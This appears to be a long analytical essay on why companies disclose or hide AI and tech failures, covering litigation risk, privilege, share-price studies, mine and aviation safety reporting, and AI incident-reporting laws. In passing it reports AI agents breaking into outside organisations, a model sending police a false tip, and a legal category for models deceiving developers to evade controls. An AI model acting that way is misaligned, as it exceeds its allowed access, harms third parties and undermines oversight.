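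Proving that a company should have known about a danger usually takes expert witnesses and an argument about industry practice, while an internal memo can show a jury that the company did know, without expert explanation. American courts have also not settled when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but that ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

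Plaintiffs get internal findings through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. These documents can include draft reports, chat messages and abandoned studies. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a judge can punish it for destroying them. Judges often keep the documents confidential at first, but many become public when lawyers use them in filings or at trial. Research that a company never published can therefore come out years later, with opposing lawyers choosing the most embarrassing sentences to quote.

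A company can also face legal action when a finding contradicts what it tells customers. Under the FTC Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove intent to deceive. If a developer advertised its chatbot as equally reliable in every language while its own tests showed a large gap, the advertisement and the test results together could be enough to prove deception. In its October demands, the FTC asked for both marketing materials and safety records, which would allow investigators to make this kind of comparison.

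The same law covers unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, but it can seek an order governing the company's later conduct, and then penalties if the company violates that order. States have their own consumer laws, and some allow a penalty for every violation, so penalties can add up quickly when a company has millions of users.

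This exposure may encourage companies to make vague promises. When a developer writes in its safety policy that it "aims to" share information, the statement is harder to prove false than a commitment to a date. OpenAI took on some legal risk when it announced its six- and twelve-day targets, because a regulator could compare them with its internal records. An open-ended timetable for complex cases reduces that risk, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

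Investors can sue if a company makes a materially false statement, or if it makes its other statements misleading by omitting a fact. They usually must also show that executives knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that investors lost money as a result. The main federal rule against securities fraud applies to private share sales as well as public ones. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate that rule's ban on misleading statements. A company that says little is therefore safer from such suits than one that describes a danger as hypothetical after it has happened.

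Google weighed these risks after its engineers found a flaw in its social network, Google+, in March 2018. The flaw could have exposed private details from up to 500,000 accounts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a memo by Google's legal and policy staff had warned that disclosure would probably bring immediate regulatory interest and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google did not tell users until October, when the newspaper was about to publish its report. Google said it had found no evidence of misuse and could not accurately identify whom to notify.

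Investors sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, because its risk disclosures had not mentioned the flaw. A federal appeals court allowed part of the case to continue in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. Unlike most of the evidence from AI companies, the memo records a fear of regulators when the decision was made. It does not prove that this fear was decisive, since Google also gave other reasons. The settlement suggests that withholding news of a flaw can cost more than announcing it early.

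### What legal privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that a chatbot gives wrong drug doses, the other side in a lawsuit normally cannot obtain that message, but it can still ask the engineer under oath what the chatbot did and demand the original test results.

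Companies also can't make ordinary research privileged by copying in a lawyer. Suppose a safety team tests every new model and sends its report to managers, engineers and the legal department. The report serves a business purpose and the team would have written it even if no legal question existed, so a court would probably order the company to hand it over. A lawyer's separate memo about the company's liability would probably stay secret.

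A related rule, work-product protection, covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A judge can still order the release of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot reasonably get it elsewhere, but lawyers' opinions and strategy receive stronger protection. OpenAI says outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its lawyers after the Hugging Face incident. This common arrangement can bring some of the experts' work under these protections.

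Having lawyers commission a report does not always keep it confidential. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, because Mandiant would have prepared much the same report for business reasons. Capital One had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

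A developer that wants others to learn from an incident can share an expert's full report with engineers, competitors and the public, but it then gives up the report's confidentiality and may have to release some related material as well. If it keeps the report within the legal department, the people who could prevent the next incident may never read it. A common compromise is to publish a separate factual account and keep the legal analysis confidential. OpenAI's technical report could serve as such an account, although readers cannot compare it with whatever the lawyers received.

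Privilege also does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced this limit in a case about research on its young users.

### Meta's research on teenagers

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving Facebook (now Meta). In a 2019 slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the research, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

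The company had studied a possible harm and kept the results from the public. But the slides reported what teenagers believed about Instagram's effects, and those beliefs could be wrong. A later court filing by school districts suing Meta, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, contained stronger evidence. It described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

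The school districts allege that Meta then ended the project and withheld the findings, even though staff privately told a senior executive that the results were valid. One employee reportedly compared the silence with that of tobacco companies. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, since people who already believed Facebook was harmful might have felt better simply because they had given it up. This objection is reasonable, but it would also have been a reason to run a better study.

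More than 40 states sued Meta in 2023, many of them alleging that it had misled the public about the safety of its products for young people. Juries reached the first major verdicts in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act, which allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, and set civil penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn about the dangers of their products. It awarded a young woman a total of $6 million, most of it from Meta.

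Lawyers in both trials used internal documents to argue that Meta knew about the risks. The New Mexico case illustrates one of the legal routes, deceptive statements, and the California case illustrates another, failure to warn. Jurors also heard from experts, former employees and people who said they had been harmed, so we cannot conclude that the research alone decided either verdict. Meta said it would appeal, and thousands of related claims were still pending.

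There is some evidence that Meta changed its research after Haugen's disclosures. The day after the Journal's article on teenage girls, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked in an email whether the company should rethink how it studied social issues. He observed that Apple seemed to do little of this research and attracted less criticism. The email, which became public through the New Mexico case, shows that he saw research as a source of trouble and considered changing course, but it does not on its own show that he did so.

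In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta staff had given Congress documents about research on virtual reality. They said that after the 2021 leak, the company tightened its rules for studying sensitive subjects, including children. Researchers could involve lawyers to keep their communications privileged, or describe their findings more vaguely. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, told a Senate committee that Meta had ordered staff to delete evidence that children were encountering sexual abuse in virtual reality.

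Meta denied suppressing research and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and wellbeing. Both accounts could be true, because a company could approve many studies while its lawyers discouraged certain questions or made the answers less specific.

In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, found some support for the employees' account. Meta had claimed privilege over several documents in which its lawyers advised researchers on studies of harm to teenagers. The judge ruled that the crime-fraud exception applied because the lawyers had apparently told staff to remove or block findings to limit the company's liability. Meta described these as routine legal discussions and said nobody had deleted any research findings. The judge allowed the city to use the documents but did not rule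 that Meta had broken the law.

Meta ended Project Mercury before Haugen's leak, so the leak cannot explain that decision. The tighter rules came after the leak, so the leak and the expected lawsuits are a more plausible cause of them. Measuring the change would require a list of the studies that Meta staff proposed each year before and after September 2021, including those that lawyers altered or managers refused. Meta's figure of nearly 180 studies covers only approvals in one division since 2022, with no earlier period for comparison.

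## Measured effects of disclosure on companies and on harm

Google's 2018 memo and Zuckerberg's 2021 email show that executives expected publicity about their companies' failures to hurt the companies, but not how much it would have hurt them. Researchers have tried to measure this damage by tracking share prices after incidents and running experiments on customers. A few studies also examine whether people suffer less harm once a company's failures are public.

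### The cost of an incident and the cost of disclosing it

Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a chatbot that leaks private conversations. Repairing the system costs $2 million even if nobody outside the company learns of the leak. If the leak becomes public, customers leave and some sue. The company may lose more if a journalist breaks the story than if it announces the leak itself.

| What happens | Company's value afterwards |
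|---|---|
| No leak | $100 million |
| A leak that nobody outside discovers | $98 million |
| A leak that the company announces | $95 million |
| A leak that a journalist exposes | $92 million |

A researcher who looked only at the announcement would see a loss of $5 million, but disclosure caused only $3 million of it. The company also can't be sure the leak will stay secret. If the probability of exposure is p, staying silent leaves the company worth 98 − 6p million dollars on average, so announcing the leak is better for its owners whenever p is more than one half.

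To measure the cost of disclosure, a researcher would need equally serious incidents that differed only in who revealed them. Such incidents are hard to find because companies choose which ones to announce. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) finds that share prices fell on average after companies reported material cyber incidents to the SEC, and fell more at small companies. Investors learned of the damage and saw the company admit it on the same day, so the fall reflects both the damage and the admission.

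Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one. If the two groups of attacks had been equally serious, withholding an attack would have reduced a company's expected loss in share value only when the chance of discovery was below about one in five (0.7 ÷ 3.6). But they concluded that companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks, so some of the larger fall probably reflects greater damage rather than a penalty for secrecy.

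### How an event study works

Most research on share prices uses event studies, which compare a company's return around the time of some news with the return it would otherwise have been expected to make. Chinchankar (2022), in *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual formula:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's actual return on the day and M is the market's return. α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share's return moves with the market's. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period.

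Suppose a company's shares fall by 3% on the day a newspaper reports that its chatbot gave dangerous advice. The market falls by 1% that day, α is 0.1% and β is 1.5. The expected return is 0.1 − 1.5 × 1 = −1.4%, so the abnormal return is −3 − (−1.4) = −1.6%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is an abnormal loss of $800 million. If the abnormal return is +0.4% the next day, the cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.2%.

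One company's result means little, because share prices move for many reasons. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall of 1.6% is unremarkable. Averaging over independent incidents reduces this noise, giving a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points with ten incidents and about 0.4 points with 120.

AI news can also move the market that researchers use as their benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that a market index may include the reaction to the news being studied. If the market in the example fell by 1% only because the chatbot story frightened investors in other AI companies, the expected return without the story would have been 0.1%. The story's true effect on the company would then be −3.1%, nearly twice the measured effect.

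### What share prices show about AI incidents

The largest of these studies on AI failures, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced company value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures had a larger effect than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

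Chinchankar's thesis fits the low ranking of fairness. It found no consistent, statistically significant abnormal returns at ten large American technology companies on days when news broke about biased AI. With so few companies, it could easily have missed a fall of 1%. Still, neither study gives the managers of a large company much reason to fear that a bias finding will sharply lower its share price, and investors give them little reason to fix the bias.

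*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents across five American companies. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) estimates an abnormal return of about −0.89% after cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. It would be surprising if an AI incident typically cost a bank more than 20 times as much as a cyber incident costs other companies.

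One company can easily distort an average of five. If one lost 90% of its value and the other four lost 3.8% each, the average would be −21.04%. Even without such an outlier, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between companies would give a margin of error of about 25 points, so the true average could be zero. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than others. The incidents may have weakened these companies, or companies already in trouble may have had more incidents. The 21% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what an AI developer would lose.

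Treating each incident as a separate observation can also exaggerate how much evidence a study has. If three banks suffer AI failures in the week of an unrelated banking scare, their shares will fall together, and the study will have closer to one observation than three. Maréchal and colleagues correct for errors correlated across companies in this way.

Some costs appear in a company's accounts whether or not investors react. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, finds that banks investing more in AI have higher operational losses per dollar of assets. The losses come mainly from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures, and the relationship is stronger at banks with weak risk management. These losses are a measure of part of the first cost in the table above, that of things going wrong, and the measure doesn't rely on publicity.

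None of these studies can show what the 2026 incidents cost OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company had publicly traded shares when it disclosed them. Investors in listed AI companies may have reacted, but their losses would not measure what the disclosures cost the two developers.

### Warning investors before something goes wrong

According to *Whose Risks Count?*, Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) found that a company's share price reacts less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Their article appeared in a magazine published by an association of business schools, and *Whose Risks Count?* does not give the size of the effect.

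A warning can reduce the fall in a company's share price on the day of an incident without saving shareholders money. Suppose a company would be worth 100 without any AI risk, and an incident would cost it 10. If investors think there is a 10% chance of an incident, they value the company at 99, and the price falls to 90 when one happens, a drop of about 9%. If a warning raises their estimate to 40%, they value the company at 96 beforehand, and the same incident causes a drop of about 6%. The company is worth 90 after the incident in both cases, so the warning only moved part of the loss to an earlier date.

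Investors seem able to adjust prices before any incident occurs. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied the stock returns of companies outside the technology industry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to estimate how well each company managed social risk. Over the two weeks after the release, the fifth of companies with the lowest ratings had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, while the fifth with the highest had about +1.0%. The ratings mattered more for companies with greater exposure to AI, and the scores for privacy and data security were most strongly linked to returns.

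Poor management could matter so much because, in their model, the extra probability of an AI incident is proportional to z(1 − s)², where z is the company's use of AI and s is the quality of its risk management, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If two companies use AI equally but one scores 0.2 for risk management and the other 0.8, the first has 16 times the extra risk (0.8² ÷ 0.2²).

ESG ratings may stand in for other qualities that investors began to value in late 2022. Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for several measures of AI exposure and found no difference in how analysts changed their profit forecasts for high-rated and low-rated companies. Options that pay out after an extreme fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for low-rated companies, which suggests that investors were worried about disasters. The pattern recurred when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman a year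 later.

Investors may care about only some kinds of AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles and found that whether a risk is priced into U.S. stocks depends on its category. It suggests that its social and environmental harm category may mix stories about jobs, inequality and resource use that affect companies in different or offsetting ways. A developer's warning about falling trainee employment could therefore worry some investors and encourage others.

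Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) used the wording of security warnings in annual reports to classify companies by whether they later had a data breach reported in the news, with about 77% accuracy. Companies that described steps to reduce the risk were less likely to have a breach, and investors' reaction to a breach depended on the kind of warning that preceded it. A specific warning may therefore indicate better preparation, which would reduce the damage from a breach as well as investors' surprise.

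Such warnings become less informative if every company copies them. *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that the link between cybersecurity warnings and later breaches weakened after SEC guidance in 2011, because companies began disclosing the risk regardless of their exposure. The generic language about AI in recent filings could be similarly uninformative. If Jiang and colleagues' result depends on informative warnings, a standard sentence about inaccurate chatbots may do little to soften the reaction to the next incident.

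### When a company admits a flaw to its customers

Customers can react differently from investors because they have to decide whether to keep using the product. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. Preparing people for its imperfections, for example by telling them its accuracy beforehand, made them more willing to accept it. A developer could reasonably expect a similar benefit from telling customers about a known weakness, at least when customers would soon discover it anyway.

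An AI system that admits uncertainty can also help users by making them rely on it less. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often, but got more of their own answers right. A company that measured only trust or usage would conclude that the warning had failed.

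People can also overreact to mistakes. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on AI failures in government. Participants were more likely to generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one official's mistake to other officials. A developer that announces a flaw could therefore hurt its competitors too, though customers might blame that developer most.

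Unlike these four studies, research on corporate crises tests whether it matters who reveals the flaw. Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation announces bad news before somebody else can. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people considered a company more credible if it disclosed a crisis itself than if they first heard about it from someone else. Those who found the company more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016) found that people paid less attention to negative coverage when the organisation had already announced the problem.

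Participants in such experiments usually read a short account of an organisation they don't depend on, and report their opinions soon afterwards. A hospital that has built its records system around a chatbot might distrust the developer but be unable to switch, while an ordinary user might switch quickly. Every participant also hears about the flaw, whereas a company weighs the modest benefit of announcing a flaw first against the chance that most customers would never have heard of it.

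A developer could use a real flaw, such as a model's weakness in Yoruba, to test whether disclosure loses customers and whether it protects them. It could give one random group of Yoruba speakers figures on the weakness directly, have an outside evaluator give a second group the same figures, and give a third group the usual general warning. It would then compare how much each group used the model over the following months and how many of its wrong answers they caught. If the errors could cause serious harm, the third group would have to be told about the weakness soon.

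### Mine safety records in financial reports

The best evidence that disclosure can reduce physical harm comes from American mines. A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Investors could already get these records from the mine safety regulator, so the law only made existing information more prominent.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Relative to the other mines, the affected mines had about 11% fewer citations for safety violations and about 13% fewer injuries after the rule took effect. Labour productivity also declined at the affected mines, which suggests that their owners gave up some output to make work safer.

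Injury figures alone would be weak evidence, because mines report their own injuries and managers under pressure could discourage workers from reporting minor ones. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. A harder problem is that an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine three months before the law passed. Managers and inspectors may have paid special attention to listed companies afterwards, even without the new reports. Comparing mines in the same period removes the effect of industry-wide changes, but not of changes that affected listed companies more.

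The study also examined share prices and mutual fund holdings, and Christensen and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from greater awareness of safety among people who read financial reports. This suggests that moving a finding from page 150 of an AI system card into a document that investors read could have an effect, even if it was already public.

But a mine owner couldn't avoid a bad safety record by declining to measure it, because regulators inspected the mines and required owners to report injuries. An AI developer under a similar rule could often avoid bad results by not testing. The study therefore shows what can happen when measurement is compulsory and the results become more visible, but not whether compulsory publication would discourage voluntary testing, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts.

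Injuries are also much easier to count than most AI harms. Suppose a developer reported 100 cases of dangerous medical advice one year and 150 the next, while use of its chatbot doubled. The reported rate would have fallen by a quarter. If the developer had also searched three times as many conversations in the second year, the real rate might have fallen much further. Developers would need to agree on what counts as a case and how to search for cases before investors could use such figures.

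### A second audit of facial analysis

A test that anyone can repeat gives a clearer measure of whether a company improves. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii classified people as men or women, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

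All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
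| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates close to those it had found at the other three. This suggests that being named mattered, because all five companies could have read the audit and started work on the problem.

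The first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, so their software might always have been worse, or might have been improving at the same speed as the named companies' software. The named companies may also have improved more on these photographs than in ordinary use, because they knew what kind of test to expect. A stronger study would test a model in 40 languages, publish the error rates for 20 chosen at random, and retest all 40 a year later with new questions. If error rates fell faster in the published languages, publicity would be the likely reason.

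The audit is also better evidence of what outsiders can achieve by exposing a flaw than of what happens when a company discloses its own. A company can fix a flaw it knows about without publishing it. Publication adds pressure from customers, journalists and competitors, which is probably strongest when an outsider controls the figures and will test again.

General-purpose AI has some flaws of this kind. The gap between a model's English and Yoruba scores is a single number that outsiders can measure repeatedly, and a developer can reduce it with better data. Other flaws involve conflicting goals, as when the British police accepted more false facial recognition matches to avoid losing investigative leads. A lower error rate can even increase harm if it leads a police force to search far more faces.

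### Harm to people who are not customers

Disclosure can help people who can't stop buying from a company because they aren't its customers, such as miners and people misidentified by face-matching software. But miners had other advantages: the law required inspections, injured workers could seek compensation, and a serious accident could close a mine. Investors therefore had good reason to treat a poor safety record as a warning about future costs.

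Disclosure of a data breach can sometimes help the people affected protect themselves. American states passed laws in different years requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used those differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6.1% on average. Someone who receives a notice can watch a bank account or cancel a card, but people who learn that employers are hiring fewer trainees because of chatbots have no equivalent way to protect themselves.

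The trainee example also lacks the features that made the other improvements measurable, because inspectors don't count jobs that companies never advertise and a developer can't restore those jobs by retraining its model. If a developer reported the loss of these jobs and hiring kept falling, the disclosure might still have been useful, because governments could use it to decide whether to pay for training. A study that measured only the developer's behaviour would miss that benefit.

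Companies sometimes act after an AI incident becomes public. *Whose Risks Count?* cites Cruise, which recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta, which shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. It attributes these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure itself.

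## Reporting duties and legal protection for those who report

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary or came out through leaks and lawsuits. Governments have begun to require developers to report the most serious AI failures, and to fine those that don't. Aviation and medicine have long tried a different approach, making it safer for people to admit mistakes.

### Duties in force or about to begin

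California has required developers of the largest models to report certain failures since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is a death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The second is a death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

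A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that rewrote it, *A. 9449*, copies California's four definitions but shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. That wording could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff had alerts for weeks before anyone connected them to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the deadline ran from "discovering" an incident, a company could argue that it discovered nothing until someone made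 the connection. Under New York's wording, officials could ask whether the earlier alerts should have been enough.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines, counted from the day a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,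 describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code but must still report serious incidents under the Act.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that American securities law gives a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, and the US attorney general can postpone the disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

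| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models | US securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2023 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incident involving the model | Material cybersecurity incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code | 4 business days |
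| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The public, through an SEC filing |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on the case |
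| Protection for the reporter | Certain staff, but not the company | No new right for private parties to sue | The code bars retaliation against people who inform the authorities | Limited shield from fraud claims over a late filing |

The European penalty can be much larger than California's. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of revenue for any developer it covers. Under the European rule, a developer with sales of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. A large company that expected to lose customers by reporting a problem might find it cheaper to pay the California fine, although concealment would also risk a scandal and further lawsuits.

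### Findings that no duty covers

No broad American law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella. The table applies the rules to four examples from earlier sections. No court has decided these questions, so the entries are only plausible readings of the texts.

| Finding | California and New York | EU code | US securities rule |
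|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not, unless the agents' conduct counts as deceiving OpenAI | Yes, within five days, if the AI Act covers models in testing | No, because neither company was listed |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | No | Probably not | No |
| A chatbot gives worse answers in Yoruba | No | Only if it causes serious harm or breaches rights law | No |
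| Chatbots reduce the hiring of trainees | No | No | No |

OpenAI's voluntary six- and twelve-day targets therefore cover some misbehaviour that the American laws leave out. California does require a public report with each new frontier model, but a developer only has to list the languages the model supports, so it could list Yoruba without publishing any accuracy figures.

Most of these duties also start only when a company finds something, so a company that doesn't look has little to report. The European Commission's code partly addresses this problem by having companies that sign it agree to check police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and to tell users and other businesses how to report them. Their boards must also monitor whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power.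 This requirement comes closer than the other rules to requiring the resources that measurement needs, but it applies only to large-scale risks and sets no minimum amounts.

Companies can also follow the rules while measuring badly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree on what it is. An official who received a weak assessment would find it hard to prove that the developer had broken the rule.

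The EU has a reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff or that police use to identify suspects. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) separates this duty from the one for general-purpose models. The duty for high-risk systems could be especially important when a system performs worse for some groups of people, because a breach of anti-discrimination law can count as a serious incident.

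In July 2026, however, the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amending law, rules for areas such as employment, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028. The law does not list the reporting article among the postponed provisions. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are postponed, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to a lack of the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance.

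The US Congress is considering several proposals but has passed none. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal, based on a "duty of care", would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions against harm. If Congress passed both, officials might treat a company's honest report as evidence that its precautions were inadequate.

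### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AI developers could repeat this failure to share warnings whenever one of them finds a flaw that its competitors' models also have.

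The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system soon afterwards. Pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details, alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

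People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension, provided the person reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and roughly 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. Immunity may have helped, but air traffic also grew over those decades and filing a report became much easier. Denmark allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. It introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for aviation in 2001, and according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's 2003 account, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Ordinary variation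 is unlikely to explain such a large increase. But the Danish law also made it an offence not to report, and a wider range of events may have been counted, so we cannot say how much of the increase came from immunity.

People also have little reason to report a mistake that the authorities are unlikely to discover, even with generous immunity. Tamuz (1987) found that reports of near misses to the American system increased after the FAA installed software that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together.

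The evidence that the reporting system made flying safer is much weaker. Fatal accidents on American airlines became far rarer after the 1970s, but airlines also adopted better training, collision-avoidance equipment and terrain warnings. No similar group of airlines went without the reporting system, so researchers have no comparison group. They can trace some corrected charts and clearer procedures to individual reports, which makes a safety benefit plausible but doesn't show how many lives the system saved.

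Pilots also have more direct reasons to report problems than AI companies do. A pilot who reports a confusing instruction may have to fly the same approach next week, and the immunity protects that pilot personally. An AI developer is a company protecting its sales, and the people its product harms may be strangers.

### Hospitals that admit errors

Hospitals provide evidence about organisations. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate injuries promptly and tell patients what had gone wrong. They apologised for mistakes and offered compensation where care had been inadequate, and patients kept the right to sue.

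Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared claims against the hospitals before and after this change. For every 100,000 patient visits or other encounters, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospitals also settled claims faster and spent less on them. But malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the same period, and the study had no comparison hospitals, so the programme may have caused only part of the decline.

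These results were better than Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) had predicted. They thought routine disclosure would probably increase claims, because most patients injured by medical care never sue and many don't know that an error harmed them. AI developers have the same reason to worry about disclosure, since two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

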